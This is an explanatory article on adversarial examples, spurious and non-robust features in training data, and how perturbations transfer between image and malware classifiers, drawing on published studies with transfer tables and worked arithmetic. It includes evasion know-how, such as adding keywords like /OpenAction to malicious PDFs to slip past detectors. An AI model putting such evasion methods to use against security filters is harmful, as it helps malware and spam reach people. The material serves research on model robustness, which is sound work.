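# Spurious correlations in training data and the weaknesses that different models share

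## Adversarial examples, spurious cues and shared weaknesses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. An input altered to fool one model often fools others as well, including models that use a different algorithm and that the attacker never examined. One explanation is that these shared weaknesses come from the training data. A dataset may contain patterns that predict the right label but are easy to disturb, and if every model trained on that dataset comes to depend on them, disturbing them will make all the models fail.

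Security researchers call the attack evasion because it is typically used to get spam or malware past a filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, places evasion among the most widely studied and effective attacks. NIST says AI and machine learning technologies "remain vulnerable to attacks".

### What a classifier learns, and how small changes mislead it

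A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes using a rule derived from examples. Its developers collect a training set of labelled inputs, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and turn each input into a list of numbers. For a photograph, these are the brightness values of the pixels. The classifier uses a formula with adjustable parameters to compute a score for each class from these numbers. Training searches for parameter values that make the average error on the labelled examples small.

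Standard training optimizes a classifier only to predict labels accurately. This objective does not distinguish the patterns that make an animal a cat from those that merely tend to appear in pictures of cats. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) observe in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which proposed the data-based explanation, that a tail or a pair of ears is no more special to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well.

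Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled an image by moving pixel values by only about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts that the network classified a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although a person could not detect the change.

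An attacker with no limits could replace the panda image with a picture of a gibbon, so the definition must limit the change. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured by a stated norm (a rule for summarising many changes as one number). The maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a perturbation δ is within budget when ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, which permits quite different attacks. On an image of 784 pixels, an L1 budget of 5,000 grey levels allows a change of about six levels to every pixel, or a flip from black to white in about twenty pixels.

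What counts as small also depends on the data. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues used a maximum-norm budget of 0.25. People can see a change of that size and still read the digit easily, but it raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

Tiny changes add up because an image has so many pixels. The simplest sort of classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the products. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. With 10,000 pixels and an average weight of 0.1, moving each pixel by only 0.01 raises the score by 10. Random noise of the same size does much less harm, because its effects on the score tend to cancel.

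### Attacks on a model the attacker never saw

The attacker has to know the model's weights to choose those directions, and an outsider usually doesn't know them. An outsider can instead train or obtain a surrogate model for the same task, compute the perturbation on it, and submit the altered input to the real target. If the target also errs, the adversarial example has transferred.

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) measured transfer by counting how often f′(x + δ) differs from f′(x) over a set of ordinary inputs x, where f′ is the target model and δ is a perturbation computed on the surrogate model f alone. They distinguished transfer between models of the same technique, such as two neural networks, from transfer across techniques, such as from a neural network to a decision tree. This distinction matters for any explanation of transfer,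 because two neural networks might share a weakness due to their shared design, but that is harder to argue for a network and a tree.

The procedure also worked in an early experiment outside images. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers that label PDF files as malicious or legitimate by counting keywords in each file's structure. Because deleting content can corrupt a PDF, they let the attacker only add keywords, and they limited the number of additions. When the attacker had full knowledge of a linear classifier, which sums weighted keyword counts, five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade it. When the researchers withheld the model and trained surrogates on just 100 files, the attack succeeded only slightly less often.

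This test was fairly generous to the attacker, who still knew what type of classifier she faced. She also used the target's own classifications to label the 100 files, though the true labels gave similar results. The keywords the attack added most often included /Comment and /OpenAction, which occur mainly in legitimate files. Anyone can insert a comment into a harmful file without making it harmless.

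### A cue that anyone can see

A keyword of that sort is a spurious cue, a pattern that goes with the label in the training data but plays no part in making the label true. Its opposite is a core feature, such as the animal's shape in a photograph of an animal. Explaining the work of Ilyas and colleagues to general readers, the weblog Boing Boing described developers who train a model to tell men from women using photographs in which all the women stand against a light background. A real collection might look more like a milder version, in which most of the women do.

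Suppose a training set contains 1,000 portraits of women and 1,000 of men, with light backdrops behind 900 of the women and 100 of the men. Labelling every portrait with a light backdrop as a woman and the rest as men would be right for 1,800 of the 2,000 portraits, or 90%, and a program can do this by averaging a few pixels near the corners. Standard training is therefore likely to pick up the rule. The finished classifier will probably combine the backdrop with hair and face, but the backdrop will still affect the score.

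When a man sits in front of a white wall, the score moves towards "woman" even though his face has not changed. If the classifier relies heavily enough on the backdrop, it misclassifies him. Anyone can cause this mistake without mathematics, a surrogate model or knowledge of the algorithm. The same wall would also work against any other model that had learned the backdrop rule from these portraits.

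The developers may well not notice. If their test portraits come from the same studio, a classifier that uses only the backdrop scores 90% on them while misjudging every man on a light background and every woman on a dark one. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traces such cues mostly to biased data selection: too few examples, groups of unequal size, or chance variation in the sample. It also cites networks trained to recognise pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals rather than signs of the disease.

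The portrait example is invented, but real image collections contain similar cues. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), researchers hid the people in photographs from two large collections, COCO and OpenImages, and left the backgrounds intact. Cues to gender remained, because the backgrounds differed significantly between people of different gender expression. The cues also carried over from one collection to the other, which suggests that they are not an accident of how one team gathered its pictures.

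### A pattern too faint to notice

A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary data but that a small, permitted perturbation can reverse. For example, a faint texture spread over thousands of pixels might be very slightly stronger in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs. A person would not see the texture, but a classifier that sums over the whole image can detect it, by the arithmetic given earlier. An attacker can reverse it by changing each pixel by a grey level or two.

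Replacing a dark curtain with a white wall changes the values of thousands of pixels by most of their range. That exceeds any limit a researcher would call small, so the image of the man in front of the wall is not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

A backdrop rule fails as soon as the photographs come from another studio, with no attacker involved, whereas a non-robust feature may hold for every natural photograph from every source and fail only when somebody sets out to reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues stress that the features they have in mind generalise well to new data and are not statistical flukes of one training set. Testing on fresh photographs from elsewhere would therefore expose the backdrop rule, but might not reveal any problem in a classifier that relies on non-robust features.

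A pattern can be both spurious, meaning it has nothing to do with the truth of the label, and non-robust, meaning a small change will reverse it. A faint trace left by one hospital's scanner, for example, could be both.

The line between what people can and cannot see is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that several networks produced for the same image. Much of the noise cancelled, and in one case frog-shaped features emerged. A single perturbation at its real size may therefore look like static to a person and still contain something recognisable. The researchers add that their findings do not rule out other factors in how perturbations work. Buckner describes a separate experiment in which people looked at nonsense images made to fool computers and guessed the computer's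 label more often than chance.

Popular accounts often treat spurious cues and non-robust features as the same thing. Boing Boing puts "spurious" in brackets after "non-robust" as though the terms were equivalent, and the portrait example suggests that adversarial examples are a subtler version of the white-wall cue. Researchers also link the two. Ye and colleagues open their survey by naming reliance on spurious correlations as a major cause of both adversarial examples and failures on new kinds of data. They may be right, but a model could stop relying on backdrops and still use non-robust features, or the reverse, and whether the two have a common cause is an open empirical question.

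### The claim in three steps

The explanation under examination applies to either sort of pattern, and it runs as follows.

1. The data contains a pattern that predicts the label and that someone can manipulate without changing what the label should be.
2. Different learning algorithms, fitted to that data, all come to rely on the pattern.
3. One manipulation of the pattern therefore fools all the resulting models.

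Each step can fail separately. The pattern might not be in the data at all, and the weakness might come from a quirk of the trained model. The pattern might be in the data, but one algorithm might use it while another finds core features that are sufficient for the task. Two models that both rely on the pattern may still respond so differently that a perturbation tuned to the first is too weak for the second or points in the wrong direction. Evidence that models fail together supports the conclusion but doesn't show that the data is responsible, since a common design could have the same effect.

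"The data" must also mean more than a single training set. Adversarial examples transfer between models trained on samples with no images in common, so the pattern must come from the source of both samples or from the way people collected them.

Researchers at first expected adversarial examples to be peculiar to the model under attack, as Buckner recalls. The PDF experiment of 2013 was evidence against this, and by the end of 2014 researchers had reported that a single altered image could fool networks with different architectures and networks trained on different subsets of the data. Goodfellow and colleagues added that the models often agree on the same wrong class, which is hard to explain if each has its own random flaws. They blamed linearity, the weigh-and-sum behaviour described above, and suggested that networks trained for the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier.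 In their account, the data made the models' weights alike, but the weakness came from the models' linearity. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues extended the study of transfer to pairs of techniques that did not include a neural network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account's basic assumption, that an image and its adversarial version lie in a region where the network behaves linearly, and found that it did not hold.

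In the same year, Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial vulnerability to the data. They argued that any two models are likely to learn similar non-robust features, because those features exist in the data and help predict the label, so a perturbation that reverses them will fool both models. They did not claim that this was the only cause, and they acknowledged that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that make no use of non-robust features.

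## How often the same input fools different algorithms and architectures

Researchers usually report transfer in a table. They attack several models built for the same task, and each model has a row as the source of adversarial examples and a column as a target. The diagonal cells show how often each model's own examples fool it, which checks that the attack works. The other cells show transfer, which is how often examples made for one model fool another.

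Two tables of transfer results are hard to compare unless their makers counted in the same way. A careful count excludes any image that the target model misclassified before it was altered, because an error on the altered version is then no evidence of transfer. Researchers also differ on whether to include attacks that fail against the source model they were made on. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which covers 306 pairs of models drawn from 18 image classifiers, includes these failures in the total, which lowers its transfer rates. Some tables give the target's accuracy on the altered images, so a low number means strong transfer.

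Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. In the 2018 comparison, examples made against the network VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but examples made against Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG-16. A transfer rate therefore depends on how good the source model is for making examples, as well as on how much the two models have in common, which is the same in both directions.

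### Transfer rates in 2026

Much recent work compares two families of image classifier, convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how much weight each patch should give to every other patch. If both families rely on the same patterns in the data, images designed to fool one should also fool the other.

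Adversarial examples made using one set of networks also fool other networks, but less reliably. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review with its own benchmark, includes an attack that computes each perturbation on four convolutional networks together. The attack fooled those four at least 99.4% of the time. On four transformer-based networks not used to make the examples, it succeeded 67.5% of the time for Visformer, 65.3% for Swin, 52.6% for PiT and 32.2% for ViT.

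These numbers depend heavily on the attack method. In the same benchmark, a method called Ghost used the same four sources but fooled the same Swin model only 9.9% of the time. A low rate may mean only that the attack was weak, so it is safest to read each cell of a transfer table as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

Transfer rates within a family of architectures can be high. For medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports that examples transferred between vision transformers 91.1% to 93.4% of the time, and between convolutional networks 72% to 82.4%. Architecture evidently affects how much two models' weaknesses overlap, and an explanation based only on the training data would have to account for that.

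### Five algorithms on handwritten digits

In the classic comparison across algorithms, Papernot and colleagues (2016) tested a neural network and four other techniques on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Logistic regression converts weighted sums of pixel values into probabilities. A support vector machine places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. A decision tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests to pixel values, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new image the label of the most similar training images.

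They first tested transfer within each technique. They split the 50,000 training images into five non-overlapping sets of 10,000, trained one model of each technique on each set, and made 10,000 adversarial examples against each of the 25 models. The examples transferred more than 94% of the time between logistic regression models and at least 49% of the time between neural networks. The other techniques were more resistant, though none was immune. Models of the same technique shared no training images, so memorised digits can't explain the result.

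To test transfer across techniques, the researchers trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 images. Examples made to fool logistic regression also fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42% of the time. The obvious thing these very different algorithms shared was their training data.

The neural network fits the explanation less well. It learned from the same images, but the examples fooled it 0.82% to 38.27% of the time, depending on which model they were made against, compared with 47.20% to 89.29% for the decision tree. Some of this spread comes from the attacks, since the perturbations made against the tree were about a tenth the size of those made against the network, logistic regression and the support vector machine. The perturbations made against the network and logistic regression were visible, with the same size limit of 0.25 that Goodfellow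 and colleagues used, so some of the agreement among the simpler models may come from damage to the image.

### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

All the digit results come from untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose in advance. For a model f, an image x with true label y, and a perturbation δ, an untargeted attack succeeds when f(x + δ) ≠ y, and a targeted attack succeeds when f(x + δ) = t, where t is the chosen class.

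Two models are more likely to share a cue if they give the same wrong answer than if they are both wrong in different ways. They might both misread a damaged picture for unrelated reasons, but if they chose randomly among the 999 wrong answers in a 1,000-class task, they would agree on about one in 999 of the pictures they both got wrong. Suppose a perturbation computed to make the source model label a picture of a pug "sea lion" also makes the target model answer "sea lion". Both models probably treat something in the perturbation as a sign of sea lions.

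This evidence isn't available when there are only two classes, because models fooled by the same input can only give the same wrong answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that security classifiers commonly have two classes. The PDF experiment described earlier could therefore show that models misclassify the same altered file, but not that they agree on what it resembles.

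In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested targeted and untargeted attacks on five networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three of the networks were ResNets of different depths. The researchers picked 100 images that all five networks classified correctly. For the targeted attack, they chose by hand a wrong label for each image, far in meaning from the right one. The table shows the percentage of untargeted examples that fooled each network, which is 100 minus the accuracy reported in the paper.

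| Source | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 87 | 82 | 81 | 89 |
| ResNet-101 | 81 | 100 | 79 | 79 | 88 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 | 80 | 100 | 79 | 82 |
| VGG-16 | 78 | 83 | 83 | 100 | 95 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 | 62 | 66 | 81 | 100 |

Adversarial examples did not clearly transfer better between models of the same family. Those made against VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 about as often as those made against the other two ResNets did. The test used only 100 images, so a difference of one percentage point represents a single image.

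These perturbations were fairly heavy, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 grey levels out of 255. Examples with a change below 2 levels still fooled the model they were computed for but did not transfer well. Random noise added to the same images was much less effective at fooling the networks than either kind of computed perturbation, so heavy distortion alone does not account for the errors.

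Targeted examples, by contrast, rarely transferred with their chosen label. Every example made its source network give that label, but the other four networks gave it for only 0% to 4% of the examples. Liu and colleagues then computed each perturbation on four networks together and tested it on the fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen label for 11% of the examples if it was GoogLeNet, 24% if it was VGG-16, and 38% to 46% if it was a ResNet. A perturbation that has to work on four networks can't depend much on the oddities of one, and its success on a fifth suggests that all five use some of the same patterns. The ResNet figures somewhat overstate transfer between architectures, because two of the four source networks were also ResNets.

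Liu and colleagues also compared the gradients and decision boundaries of different networks. A model's gradient at an image is the direction of change that raises its error fastest, and its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes from one class to another. For most images, the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, which counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' proposal that perturbations transfer because models end up with similar weights. But the boundaries that Liu and colleagues plotted around an example image lay close together. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, likewise found that different models' boundaries are close in arbitrary directions, including harmless ones. Perturbations can transfer between models with very different gradients because a step far from the attacked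 model's worst direction can still cross its boundary if the step is long enough. This would also explain why transfer needed the heavier perturbations.

### When two models make different mistakes

Counts of untargeted transfer include both target models that make the same error as the source model and those that make a different one. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) separated these cases in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They considered only images that both models had classified correctly and whose altered versions fooled the source, then recorded whether the target stayed correct, made the same mistake or made a different one. They used 2,000 test images from each of three ten-class datasets. They trained every architecture three times, twice from the same starting weights and once from different ones.

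When a target model misclassified an example that had fooled the source model, it usually chose the same wrong class. Across targets, the rate of these shared mistakes correlated with the overall error rate at above 0.99. In one targeted test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 4,586 examples fooled the source, ResNet-18. The target, VGG-16, classified 3,910 of them correctly, chose the same wrong class as ResNet-18 for 426, and chose a different wrong class for 250. Shared mistakes therefore made up 63% of VGG-16's errors, compared with the 11% expected from random choice among the nine wrong classes.

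Two models can make the same mistake because some classes look alike, rather than because both respond to the same faint pattern. The supplement to the published version, *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), includes a test on 100 aircraft variants, where chance agreement would be 1%. Untargeted attacks produced the same mistake at a high rate, but two networks might name the same wrong Boeing because it looks most like the right one. Choosing the target class at random removes most of this problem. The same mistake then made up 6.0% to 9.8% of the errors in one pairing of ResNet-18 and VGG-16, which is lower but still well above chance.

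Different mistakes, where two models assign the same altered image to different wrong classes, are harder to explain if all models learn the same thing. On STL-10, another photograph collection, they made up around 20% of outcomes for one targeted attack, even when the source and target models had the same architecture and starting weights. Larger perturbations led both models to the same wrong class more often, but did not reduce the different mistakes. Waseda and colleagues suggest that one altered image can contain non-robust features of several wrong classes, and that models differ in how much they rely on each feature.

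To test this, they perturbed CIFAR-10 training images so that ResNet-18 would give one randomly chosen wrong class and VGG-16 another, and this worked more than 90% of the time. Using a method from Ilyas and colleagues, they then relabelled the altered images with one of the two wrong classes, trained new networks on them, and tested the networks on ordinary images with correct labels. If the perturbations contained nothing predictive, the new networks would be right about 10% of the time. New VGG-16 networks reached 53.9% with the labels meant for ResNet-18 and 71.0% with those meant for VGG-16, so the same images contained useful patterns of both classes. The support is uneven, however, because a new ResNet-18 trained with the labels meant for VGG-16 reached only 10.2%, hardly better than guessing.

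A worked example in the supplement shows how models can use the same features without sharing a weakness. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and the data has 1,000 weak features, each of which leans towards the label by 0.11 standard deviations. Classifier A gives them weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000, and classifier B uses the same weights in reverse order. Both classifiers are right more than 99% of the time. An attacker then reverses the lean of the first 500 features. These have about a quarter of A's total weight and three quarters of B's, so A is still right more than 90% of the time, while B is wrong more than 90% of the time.

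Waseda and colleagues report that Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model on MNIST digits with an added artificial pattern, then made examples that fooled only one of the two. Nakkiran built examples that don't transfer even to a second network with the same architecture and training data.

### Sources that are slightly robust

Targeted transfer improved greatly when researchers changed the source model. Adversarial training, normally a defence, fits a model to training inputs perturbed to raise its error as much as possible within a set limit on the size of the perturbation. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, used it to make better source models. They used ResNet-50 networks trained with different limits to attack 1,000 ImageNet images, each from a different class and with a randomly assigned target class. The attacks could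 not change any pixel by more than 16 grey levels out of 255.

The table shows the percentage of examples to which each target model assigned the chosen label. The column headings give the budget used to train the source model, measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes). A budget of 0 means standard training.

| Target | Budget 0 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
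| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9 | 52.5 | 47.2 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

The first three targets are convolutional networks and the last two are transformers. CLIP is the most different of them, because its developers trained it to match images with written descriptions rather than to sort them into ImageNet's classes. Targeted attacks made with a standard ResNet-50 almost always failed against CLIP, while those made with a source with a training budget of 1 succeeded on more than a quarter of the images.

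Liu and colleagues had earlier found almost no targeted transfer between single standard networks, but the table shows that a better attack reached 40% on VGG-16 with a standard source network. Much of the improvement came from the choice of score that the attack was designed to raise. With a more conventional score, the rate from the same source network was 9.6%.

Springer and colleagues also tested whether perturbing an image to change one network's internal responses changes another's in the same way. They perturbed an image until the last internal layer of the source, a ResNet-50, responded almost as it did to an unrelated image. They then measured how similar the target's internal responses to the two images were, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for responses that point in the same direction. For VGG-16, the similarity was 0.333 with a standard source, 0.528 with a source trained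 with a budget of 0.1, and 0.333 again with a budget of 5. For ViT, the corresponding figures were 0.066, 0.195 and 0.086.

Springer and colleagues concluded that two standard networks need not have many features in common, and that transfer between them may depend on a few features that are especially easy to disturb. Their claim is narrower than that of Ilyas and colleagues, who expect any two models to learn similar non-robust features. Springer and colleagues think slightly robust networks are good sources of transferable examples because their features overlap with those of every standard network tested. They suggest that as the perturbations used in training get larger, the source network stops using many features that standard networks still use, so its examples transfer less.

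They used only ResNet-50 as a source. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) covers both convolutional and transformer sources. It reports that attacks built on adversarially trained models transferred better than attacks built on standard models, both from convolutional networks to transformers and the reverse. The effect was strongest when the target was also adversarially trained. When source and target were both adversarially trained convolutional networks, the target's accuracy fell to 9.02%.

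### How alike the models are inside

Researchers can also compare networks without an attack, by measuring how similarly their internal layers respond to the same images. Ordinary photographs overstate the similarity. A dog's ears usually appear together with its fur, so a network that uses ears and a network that uses fur will respond alike. To avoid this, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) used image inversion in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*. They altered a picture of one class until a network responded to it as it did to a photograph of another class. The altered picture then contained the features that this network used and few of the photograph's other features.

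The blog summary *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* reports that similarity between architectures averaged 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Similarity was much lower on the inverted images, but it rose with adversarial training, and a more robust network was more similar to every other architecture, whether or not the other was robust. This seems to conflict with the finding that adversarial examples from very robust sources transfer less well. One likely reason is that an adversarial example can change the image only slightly, and a very robust source hardly responds to such small changes, while image inversion can change the picture as much as it needs to.

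In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) repeated the comparison with four measures of similarity and more datasets. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness in every case. On ordinary images, it rose clearly for full ImageNet, but for a 100-class subset and for CIFAR-10 only one of the four measures showed a significant trend. The dataset therefore influences how similar robust networks become.

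Klabunde and colleagues found that robust networks had more similar internal responses than standard networks did, but agreed less often on how to classify ordinary images. They traced the disagreement to the final layer, which converts internal responses into a class. Retraining that layer made the networks' answers more alike.

Training the same architecture repeatedly provides a baseline for comparing different architectures. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) notes that two runs can reach the same accuracy and still disagree on individual images. These differences are usually small compared with those between architectures. Somepalli and colleagues, in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), found similar decision boundaries across training runs. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack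 Transferability* (2022) compared 69 ImageNet architectures by how often adversarial attacks transferred between models, and found that changing the starting weights or training settings altered these rates less than changing the architecture did.

### Changing the data and keeping the architecture

Nearly all these comparisons vary the model but keep the data fixed, so they can't show that the shared weaknesses would disappear if the data changed. Even the five sets of digits that Papernot and colleagues used came from one collection.

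*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports the reverse comparison, in which one architecture, ResNet-18, was trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. It measures whether one network ignores the same input changes as the other. The overlap was greater in early layers than in later ones, and adversarial training increased it in every layer. This is weak evidence about transfer because it doesn't count errors under attack. The two datasets are also similar, since both were taken from the same larger collection of small web images.

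Attacks can also transfer between more distant datasets. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) computed perturbations on four ImageNet networks, changing each pixel by at most 10 grey levels, and tested them on classifiers trained on other datasets. After the attack, accuracy was 21.73% on CIFAR-100, 29.15% on bird species, 46.47% on cars and 85.85% on photographs of house numbers. These classifiers have different accuracies on unaltered images, so the figures don't rank them by vulnerability. But the results make it unlikely that transfer depends only on quirks of one dataset. The relevant patterns might be common to photographs in general, or the networks might share a weakness that has little to do with the data.

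Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. By their subjective judgement, 76% of the targeted examples computed on four networks received irrelevant labels, and 18% received labels close in meaning to the target label. For examples computed on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Clarifai may have trained its model on photographs much like ImageNet's, so this result doesn't separate the influence of the data from that of the model either.

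A cleaner test would be to train one architecture on two independently collected datasets with the same classes, then compare how often targeted attacks transfer between models trained on different datasets and between models trained on the same one. Ilyas and colleagues instead changed the training images. They found that the architectures that learned most from the perturbed images were also the easiest to fool with transferred attacks.

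## How training turns predictive patterns into shared weaknesses

Ilyas and colleagues explain this link between learning and transfer by looking at what training rewards. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. Their basic setting has two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. They rescale every feature so its average over the data is 0 and its variance, a measure of spread, is 1.

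### Useful features and robust features

The usefulness of a feature is the average of y × f(x) over the data, written E[y·f(x)]. It is positive if the feature tends to be high for one class and low for the other, and zero if the feature has no linear relation to the label. Robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input:

E[ min over permitted δ of y·f(x + δ) ]

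A feature is robust if this second average is still positive. It is useful but non-robust if the first average is clearly above zero but the attacker can push the second below zero.

A classifier in this framework answers with the sign of a weighted sum of its features. The simplest loss that training could minimise is minus the average of y times that sum. If the two classes are equally common, this works out as

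loss = −Σ w_f · E[y·f(x)]

where w_f is the weight on feature f. Each feature enters the formula only through its usefulness, and the perturbation δ does not appear. Two equally useful features therefore lower the loss by the same amount, even if an attacker can reverse one and not the other. Practical losses are more complicated, but standard training still computes them on unaltered inputs, so the difference between the two features counts only in adversarial training.

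The backdrop in the portrait example has a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by the same measure, if a light backdrop counts as +1 and a dark one as −1. It is spurious but still a robust feature by this definition, because "robust" means only that the feature is hard to reverse within the budget.

The definition also covers an awkward case, which Ilyas and colleagues credit to Gabriel Goh. Suppose someone adds a faint pattern that predicts nothing to a robust, useful feature. The sum still predicts the label, but an attacker can reverse that prediction by changing the faint pattern, so the sum counts as a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues answer that such combinations can't explain their experiments, because networks trained on them would not have learned to classify ordinary images.

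### A hundred weak patterns and one strong one

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe artificial data in which the consequences are easy to calculate. In a version with round numbers, each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and one strong feature that equals y 95% of the time and −y the other 5%. Each input also has 100 weak features, each equal to 0.3y plus independent noise with a variance of 1.

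The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 61.8% of the time. Averaging all 100 features keeps the mean shift of 0.3 towards the label but reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.1. The result is, on average, three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

Now an attacker shifts every feature by 0.6 against the label. The weak features lean 0.3 the wrong way, and their average is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.4, or from −1 to −0.4, so its sign doesn't change.

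| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness after the shift | Accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 0.29 | −0.29 | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| Average of 100 weak features | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature | 0.90 | 0.30 | 95% | 95% |

The average of the weak features is slightly more predictive than the strong feature, so training only for accuracy favors relying on that average.

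Tsipras and colleagues proved that this problem extends beyond averaging. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, any classifier's accuracy under attack on this data is at most 19 times its ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

This happens because the shift makes the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. An altered input whose strong feature is still right therefore looks the same to the classifier as an ordinary input of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. Such ordinary inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier that errs on 1% of all inputs can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It assigns the rest to the opposite class, so it must also assign at least four fifths of the altered inputs that look like them to that class, which is wrong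 for the altered inputs.

The attacker can do this without knowing anything about the classifier. The same shift defeats a neural network, a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier, if it is accurate on ordinary inputs. In this artificial setting, the data alone causes the shared weakness, and collecting more of the same data would not help. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this might hint at why attacks transfer between models in practice.

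Whether real data is like this depends largely on how good its core features are. The bound applies only because the strong feature is sometimes wrong, and people seem to recognise most photographs both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate, non-robust one, so the training method produces a weakness that the data allows but does not require.

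Tsipras and colleagues tested this account on MNIST digits with linear classifiers. Standard training gave weight even to features only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. When they kept only the more predictive features, standard training produced a robust classifier. Adding weaker features raised accuracy but lowered robustness.

### How much two learners must have in common

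The attacker in that example shifted all 100 weak features. An attacker who computes a perturbation on a surrogate model will usually shift only the features that model uses. Suppose learner A averages features 1 to 50. It is right 98.3% of the time, and shifting those 50 features by 0.6 reduces its accuracy to 1.7%.

Learner B was trained on the same data but uses features 51 to 100. It is as accurate as A, and its accuracy stays at 98.3% under the attack. Learner C uses features 26 to 75. After the attack, half of its features lean toward the correct label and half lean equally far toward the wrong one, so they cancel out and its accuracy falls to 50%.

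The same arithmetic gives the accuracy of any learner that averages 50 of the features, after an attack designed for A:

| Features shared with A | Accuracy after a shift of 0.6 | Accuracy after a shift of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 10 of 50 | 89.8% | 80.2% |
| 25 of 50 | 50.0% | 14.4% |
| 40 of 50 | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| 50 of 50 | 1.7% | below 0.1% |

Transfer therefore requires the learners to use some of the same features, and training on the same data doesn't guarantee that they will. A larger perturbation can make up for a smaller overlap in features, which may be another reason Liu and colleagues saw transfer only with fairly heavy perturbations.

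*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that, for linear models, how well an attack transfers from one model to another is directly related to how similar the two are. A Rashomon set is the collection of models that perform almost equally well on a dataset. The researchers attacked the best model, then searched the set for the model that did best on the attacked data. The stronger the attack, the less this model resembled the original. Models with about the same accuracy can therefore differ enough to escape attacks on one another, as B escapes the attack on A.

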